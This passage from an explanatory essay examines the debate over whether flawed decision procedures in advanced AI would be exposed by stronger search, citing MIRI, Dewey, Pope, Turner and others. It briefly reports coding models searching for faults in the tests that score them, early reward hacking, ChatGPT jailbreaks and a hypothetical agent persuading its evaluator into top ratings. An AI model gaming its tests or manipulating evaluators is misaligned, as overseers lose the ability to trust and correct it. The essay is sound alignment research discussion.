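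Some methods of training language models make this kind of comparison. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one player defects. The model cooperates in 12 attempts and defects in four, and the trainer scores each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15. A cooperating attempt is paired with 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and scores 2.2, while a defecting attempt is paired with 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores 4.2.

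The average of all 16 is 2.7. Training that encourages above-average attempts and discourages the rest will therefore make defection more common. Defectors score above average in any mixed group, so this continues until every attempt defects and scores 1, rather than the 3 each would have scored if all had cooperated.

Bell and colleagues found the same pattern in the repeated Newcomb game. More optimization makes the model do worse, even though the score correctly records what each attempt earned. In a small experiment, training of roughly this kind made the open model Kimi K2.6 more favourable to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion. The experimenters designed the games to bring out the effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not that it is common in commercial training.

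The optimization in that experiment was training, which changed how the model chose. Step 4 also needs evidence from a system whose flaw stays fixed while it searches harder. None of these studies shows a flaw in self-referential reasoning that grows as a deployed system searches more. The clearest examples are still proofs about hypothetical programs.

### Achilles heels

Casper thinks even a superintelligent system could have stable, rarely visible weaknesses, which he calls Achilles heels. Design or training must be able to introduce such a weakness. His hypothesis would be false if people could rarely or never build a system at or above the human level that had one.

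One of his examples is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which is about an agent's beliefs about its own situation. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Suppose she says one half and is a causal reasoner.

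On Sunday she accepts a bet that loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails, because she expects to gain $1.50. Each time she wakes, she accepts another that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails, because she expects to gain $1. If the coin lands heads, she wakes once, so she loses $13 and wins $11. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, so she wins $16 and loses $9 twice. Either way she loses $2 overall. More time to calculate doesn't help her, because she treats each waking as a separate choice. The weakness is hard to notice because few agents have their memories erased between bets.

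KataGo's weakness has most of the features of an Achilles heel. It came from training, survived years of use and several attempts at repair, and did no visible harm until somebody looked for it. An expert's win against KataGo despite a huge handicap also supports Casper's broader point that people can sometimes reliably outsmart a system that is much better than they are. But the flaw is a misjudged pattern of stones rather than a mistaken theory of choice, so it supports the general idea of a hidden weakness more than the claim about decision theory. The language models' inconsistencies are a poor match for an Achilles heel because researchers find them with ordinary questions.

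Casper questions how long such weaknesses would last. Most of those on his list would not automatically carry over if a flawed agent built a successor. Experiments on KataGo can't test this, because KataGo can't rewrite itself or design its replacement. Casper also expects an agent that understands decision theory well to be better at removing its weaknesses. Models that answer nearly every DTBench question correctly already have much of that understanding.

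## What critics say against the extrapolation, and the replies

Daniel Dewey knew MIRI's research well and doubted that it would help much. In 2017 he led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant, and published his assessment of what MIRI then called highly reliable agent design. This was MIRI's attempt to describe, completely and from first principles, how an agent should reason and choose.

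Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down why MIRI thought this so important. The version he found most convincing assumes that advanced AI will have enormous effects and that at some point people will be unable to step in. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. Dewey pointed out that this case doesn't depend on any particular kind of failure. Its conclusion is roughly the same as that of the five-step argument, but it includes no account of what would expose the flaws.

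### Whether the theory will fit the systems

Dewey put the probability that such a theory would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25%. He found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but MIRI was hoping for much more than that.

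The theory also had few advocates among AI researchers, including among the professors Open Philanthropy had asked to review five of MIRI's papers. Because of this, he lowered his estimate of the chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned systems, putting it at about 20%. He admitted that the lack of advocates might be weak evidence, since few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, yet he believed it was a real advance in philosophy.

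An alternative approach lowered the figure to about 10%. Developers could train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then require a series of steps that people endorse, and the system would look for edge cases only if human reasoning supported doing so.

This is a serious objection to step 3, because it removes the search that is supposed to reach the flaw. It is weaker against step 4, because people endorse plenty of bad reasoning. Many would make the refrigerator buyer's mistake of treating related risks as independent, and a system that learned from them would make it too. Errors also accumulate. If 99.9% of the steps people endorse are sound, and errors are independent, a chain of ten steps has a 99% chance of being entirely sound, but a chain of a thousand has only a 37% chance. As a partial safeguard, Dewey proposed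 designing systems that notice when they are in unfamiliar situations and then act more cautiously and consult people more.

He also expected that if the lack of a theory did leave serious problems, some would show up first in weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them. He made an exception for a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Reward hacking has since fitted his prediction quite well, because developers saw it early, often and in the open. But those failures mostly involve flawed scores, so researchers have learned little from them about flawed decision procedures.

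Soares replied on MIRI's behalf that Dewey's summary was decent, but he wanted to change the premise about minor mistakes. In his version, many choices that seem small early in a design can make the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies such text without checking that it has enough room can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Attackers were still exploiting this decades later.

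The example shows that a poor choice can become damaging once other people have built on it. This is closer to the worry that successors will inherit a mistake than to the claim that an agent's own search will find one, since in C's case outsiders did the searching.

Soares also conceded that he expected an AGI's code to have bugs. He thought a design with a serious flaw would most likely not work, and that another likely result was a system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. If a careful team failed, he expected it either to get stuck before building an AGI or to see that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. The developers can see the problem in both cases, so neither involves the kind of hidden flaw that the five-step argument is about.

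Dewey asked Soares to name a failure that some part of the research would prevent. Soares answered that an open problem usually didn't correspond simply to one failure. For example, a better understanding of counterfactuals should make AI systems easier to understand in general, and so help with many failures.

### Solving the foundations later

Shah accepts more of MIRI's argument than Dewey does. He finds it plausible that aligning systems much more powerful than humans requires the kind of understanding MIRI is looking for, though he finds the opposite plausible too. He expects people to build moderately powerful systems first, and he thinks they can make those safe by working directly on machine learning methods. These systems could then help solve the foundational problems before anyone builds stronger ones.

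Shah thinks updateless decision theory has little to do with understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and that the same will probably be true of the first powerful AI systems. One reply was that older theories, such as probability theory and game theory, have a lot to do with understanding how to build systems like AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and that the newer theory might become just as useful if it succeeds. Shah agreed that this would prove him wrong but would be surprised if it happened, assuming powerful AI arrives soon.

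His plan requires a system that is good enough at research to help with the foundations but not yet powerful enough to be dangerous without them. People must also be able to judge its answers. In 2012, Yudkowsky had objected to any proposal that an AI should work out a philosophical answer its designers could not find. He argued that such questions are hard because nobody knows what procedure would give the right answer, not because they need too much computing, and gave the example of a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will. The objection is weaker for the mathematical parts of the field, where people can often check a proof that they couldn't have found.

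A bolder suggestion is to let the AI repair its own decision theory. In 2018 Michael Cohen, who shared most of MIRI's views, told Yudkowsky that an aligned superintelligence built on causal decision theory had a more than 99% chance of turning out well. He argued that if its decision theory could be exploited, it would replace itself with something better before any dangerous rival appeared.

Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose the sum is $10 and the second player will refuse any offer below $9.99. A causal reasoner treats this policy as fixed and offers $9.99, because one cent is better than nothing. It would also design its successor to give in, because it believes its choice of successor can't affect the other player's policy. But the other player refuses lower offers only because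 it has predicted that the successor will give in.

Cohen questioned whether such a player could tell which agents to exploit. If it exploited every agent descended from a causal reasoner, its targets might include any AI built by people, since some people reason causally. He also argued that the first superintelligence would be a success only if it could keep any serious challenger from being built, in which case the weakness would not matter. This restricts the argument substantially, because the flaw matters only if there is a rival of comparable power.

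Yudkowsky himself thought that developers could plausibly get away with using causal decision theory in a first AGI that had a limited task, reasoned about a narrow range of things and could not freely rewrite itself. He still wanted them to understand the better theory, so they would know which restrictions they were relying on. He compared this to a programmer choosing the simpler of two sorting methods, a choice he would trust more if the programmer also understood the other method.

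Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory for many years, doubts that people can settle the subject before they build a potentially superintelligent AI. In *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), he points out that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and that any definition might itself be flawed. Researchers could therefore search for a very long time and still be unable to rule out flaws they had missed. He concludes that the AI must be able to find and fix such flaws itself, and he thinks this requires people to understand what good philosophical reasoning is.

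Under the post, a commenter asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove its flaws if nobody could verify that it was free of them. Dai guessed that an AI that starts with a roughly right method of doing philosophy may be able to improve it by reflection, while one that starts with a roughly right decision theory may settle on a wrong one. More recently he has said that he worries less about an AI choosing causal decision theory than about subtler mistakes, such as simulating another agent for too long before bargaining with it. That would give the other agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal that favors itself.

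### Whether training is like an attack

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the analogy with computer security is misleading. Attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. A training process does not adapt to defeat the people who use it, so nothing is working to make an alignment method's failures more common. Pope therefore considers a method that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time very close to a full solution.

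He adds that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a security system. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a network often does little harm. A password system, by contrast, adds random text to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. If it adds the text after hashing instead, the protection nearly disappears.

Tolerance of such changes is weak evidence about what a determined search would find. KataGo plays superbly in ordinary games, but a program trained to beat it still found positions that KataGo misjudged. Pope's 99% figure is the share of training runs that turn out well, so someone who trains one system faces a 1% risk that it turns out badly. If the figure were instead the share of options that a system judges correctly, the system's own search might concentrate on the other 1%. In the earlier numerical illustration,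 flawed options were one in 10,000 of those available but made up 91% of choices.

Pope argues that what matters is whether a system moves towards or away from the inputs that would break its values, not whether it can withstand every possible input. Any person would behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, but people try to avoid such situations. In 2023, users looked for prompts that would get around ChatGPT's rules, but ChatGPT itself did not steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. Since then, coding models have searched for faults in the tests that score them, so some systems do move towards the weak points on that kind of task.

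One of Pope's critics agreed that training is not an adversary, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Whoever chooses the score and the training data needs to ask what kind of program the search will find. Pope and the critic also agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. The critic thought most choices of score and data would fail to produce an aligned system, while Pope thinks large pretrained models already make it much easier to produce one. They disagree about the values that training produces, so neither offers much evidence about an agent with the right values and a faulty way of choosing.

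### Whether a claimed flaw needs a demonstration

Some critics think MIRI's supporters have taken the wrong lesson from computer security, where the custom is that anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability should produce a working demonstration or stop talking about it. One reason for this custom is that people remember warnings that come true and forget the rest, so someone who lists every conceivable danger will eventually look wise.

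One of these critics compares two hardware flaws, Rowhammer and Meltdown. Rowhammer lets a program corrupt memory it shouldn't be able to change by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory. The known attacks are slow and tricky, so few people worry about them. Meltdown, a processor flaw, came with a demonstration that read passwords out of another program, and the critic believes Intel took it seriously only because of demonstrations like this.

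The same sceptics cite an example from AI. Some alignment researchers had warned that training could produce a small process inside a network that would steer the training towards its own ends. Someone produced such a process in a toy setting, but the sceptics say it faded or disappeared when someone else tried a more realistic setting.

The best reply is that claiming a particular flaw exists is different from doubting that a system has none. Someone who says a program has a certain hole should be able to show it. But if the program's author is 99.99999% sure that it has no holes, a sceptic can reasonably call this overconfident without having found one.

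Critics answer that sceptics of software security can point to decades of broken software, while AI has no comparable history of hidden flaws in decision procedures. When Mozilla's developers fixed Firefox crashes that showed signs of memory corruption, they presumed that attackers could exploit some of them. Nobody had demonstrated this, but similar bugs had led to many break-ins before.

A theorem can sometimes make up for a lack of historical evidence. In 2006, when the most impressive thing a quantum computer had done was factor 15 into 3 and 5, cryptographers were already holding a conference on codes that would resist quantum computers. They were worried because Shor's algorithm showed what a larger machine could do. The five-and-ten problem is also a proof about a machine that nobody has built. But people were trying hard to build quantum computers, while hardly anyone is trying to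 build an agent that acts on proofs about its own source code.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) rigorously examines the ways AIXI is commonly said to fail as a model of an embedded agent. This partly meets the demand for demonstrations, at least for idealized agents. But AIXI has unlimited computing power from the start, so its failures don't by themselves show that a flaw grows as an agent searches harder.

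Step 5 is the claim that this growth occurs. It is easy to believe that a complicated agent has some flaw, and people should take that possibility seriously even without a demonstration. But the claim that more search will expose the flaw and make it decisive is much more specific, so it seems fair to ask for a demonstration of it.

### Agents that don't chase the highest rating

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agrees that hard search exposes flaws in whatever evaluates the options. He concludes that nobody should build an agent around such a search. In 2022, he and Garrett Baker illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school.

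In one version of the story, the boy comes to care about doing whatever his mother would rate highly, while in the other he cares about working hard and behaving well. At first both boys do the same things. As the first boy gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became superintelligent, he might find an argument so persuasive that she would give him the highest possible rating whatever he did. The second boy has no reason to look for such an argument, because it would not help him work hard or behave well.

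Turner thinks the same problem would arise for a machine that searched for the plan an evaluator rates highest, even if the goal were as simple as planting flowers or making diamonds. He infers that the design causes the problem, not the complexity of human values. A person who picks the most fun-sounding of five plans for the afternoon may overrate it a little, but is unlikely to come to much harm.

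Shah also expects useful AI systems to look very different from a machine that ruthlessly pursues a simple goal. They might be uncertain about what people want, which would steer them away from extreme outcomes, since those tend to be good for only a few goals. Suppose a system considers ten possible goals equally likely. An extreme plan is worth 100 under one goal and nothing under the rest, while an ordinary plan is worth 20 under all ten. The extreme plan is worth 10 on average, so the system prefers the ordinary one. This protection depends on the right goal being among the ten and on the system's probabilities being reasonable.

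Garrabrant and Rob Bensinger answer critics who see no danger without an adversary. They argue that extreme search causes trouble even if nothing in the system is hostile, because an objective often reaches its maximum in strange and extreme cases. Bensinger quotes Soares on a program with a dozen holes that matter little in ordinary use. An attacker can find all twelve and combine them in a way the programmer never considered. Soares thinks a system that searches a very large space can similarly end up in situations its designers never pictured. Bensinger adds that MIRI doesn't want to fight a hostile AI either, and he describes Yudkowsky's position as being that most of the difficulty lies in not building one.

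This doesn't really answer Turner, who objects to the extreme search itself. A better reply is that the second boy still has to predict which plans will lead to hard work. If he compares a million plans, the one that looks best will probably be one whose results he has overestimated, even though he cares about the right thing. Turner's proposal removes the incentive to fool an evaluator, but it protects against prediction errors only if the agent also searches less widely or can correct its predictions. Turner grants that something else could go wrong with the second boy.

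### The puzzles as signs of confusion

Some researchers who work on these puzzles, and their colleagues, say that critics misunderstand what the puzzles are for. According to Bensinger, MIRI studied decision theory because the puzzles revealed gaps in the existing understanding of how reasoning and choice work. If a model of an agent breaks down as soon as the agent becomes part of its own world, the model is wrong, and a better one might clear up many other questions about AI. Bensinger says MIRI was not trying to make sure that AI systems would follow the right decision theory. It was enough for good reasoning to arise in a system by accident, provided the system was safe and reliable.

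Demski and Garrabrant argue similarly in MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, which concludes the online version of their work on embedded agents. They worry that developers may build powerful systems while still using the wrong basic concepts. They don't expect researchers to correct those concepts just by making systems more capable, since evolution produced human brains through brute-force search, which requires no understanding. In most cases they aren't trying to connect a puzzle to a specific failure, and they don't imagine that developers will write future AI systems in formal logic.

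In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the first post in the same series, Garrabrant says the series covers mostly the same problems as MIRI's earlier agenda. The agenda presented them as things MIRI's researchers wished they understood about aligning AI, while the series organizes them around a single question the researchers are curious about.

MIRI explained this view in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue by Yudkowsky set in a world where people want to reach the Moon but haven't yet invented calculus. A researcher says the right path may not be very straight and may not involve pointing the rocket at the Moon. Her questioner, Alfonso, asks whether she expects invisible barriers or unusually strong winds. He is looking for a particular hazard, but she means that nobody understands trajectories well enough to plan the trip. On this view, critics make Alfonso's mistake when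 they ask which disaster a decision theory puzzle predicts.

The dialogue makes the position clear but provides little evidence for it, and one of its defenders said it was never meant as an argument. One reader came away less convinced by MIRI's research, partly because they expected real AI researchers to be much more competent than the engineers in the story. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newtonian mechanics would have been very useful for reaching the Moon but points out that it was not enough, since engineers had many other problems to solve. The analogy works because trajectories turned out to have a compact theory. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose ideas shaped Dewey's alternative, suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy, in which case a similarly compact theory of agents may not exist.

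Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, sort the reasons for doing this research into four cases.

| Case for the research | What it should produce | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for safety | It may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Other research also clears up confusion, and an inexact theory may be of little help |
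| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one agent that people understand | No such theory may exist, or it may be too demanding to use |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do | The same |

The five-step argument fits best under incidental utility, where Rice and Manheim cite Dai's view that decision theory research can help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. Bensinger's explanation and the rocket analogy belong under deconfusion. No MIRI researcher seems to have argued for prediction, although critics sometimes write as if they had. The independent researcher John Wentworth, however, has said that he is working towards prediction.

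Moving from the direct claim to deconfusion avoids several of the objections. Pope's point that training is not an attacker no longer applies, because nobody is saying that an attack will happen. The five-and-ten problem meets the demand for a demonstration, since it shows that a standard way of formalizing choice goes wrong. But this move gives up the claim that a hidden flaw in a system's reasoning will become decisive as the system gets stronger. A theorist can be confused about counterfactuals while a trained system handles them well, just as people take the ten-dollar bill without a theory of why.

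*Embedded Curiosities* retains some of the direct claim when it says that treating an agent as separate from its world is an approximation that is especially likely to break down as AI systems get smarter. This might mean only that the approximation will describe such systems badly. If it means that the systems themselves will malfunction, the objections to step 4 apply again.

The defenders' position is no more modest overall without the direct claim. In Rice and Manheim's account, the incidental utility case requires only that the research have some value, whereas the deconfusion case holds that there is no hope of aligning smarter-than-human AI without it. Defenders of the deconfusion case have to show that AI safety matters, that work on machine learning safety is unlikely to succeed by itself, and that a better theory of agency can be found and would help. Dewey and Shah mainly dispute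 the second claim, and Christiano doubts the third.

That list doesn't directly include evidence about whether search exposes flawed reasoning. Someone could reject step 4 and still want a better theory of agency, or accept step 4 and doubt that anyone will find a theory in time. In a more recent discussion of MIRI's early priorities, one participant who still considers decision theory important thought it had been worth a sizeable investment about fifteen years earlier, in case the problem turned out to be relatively easy. The participant added that it has not proved easy so far.
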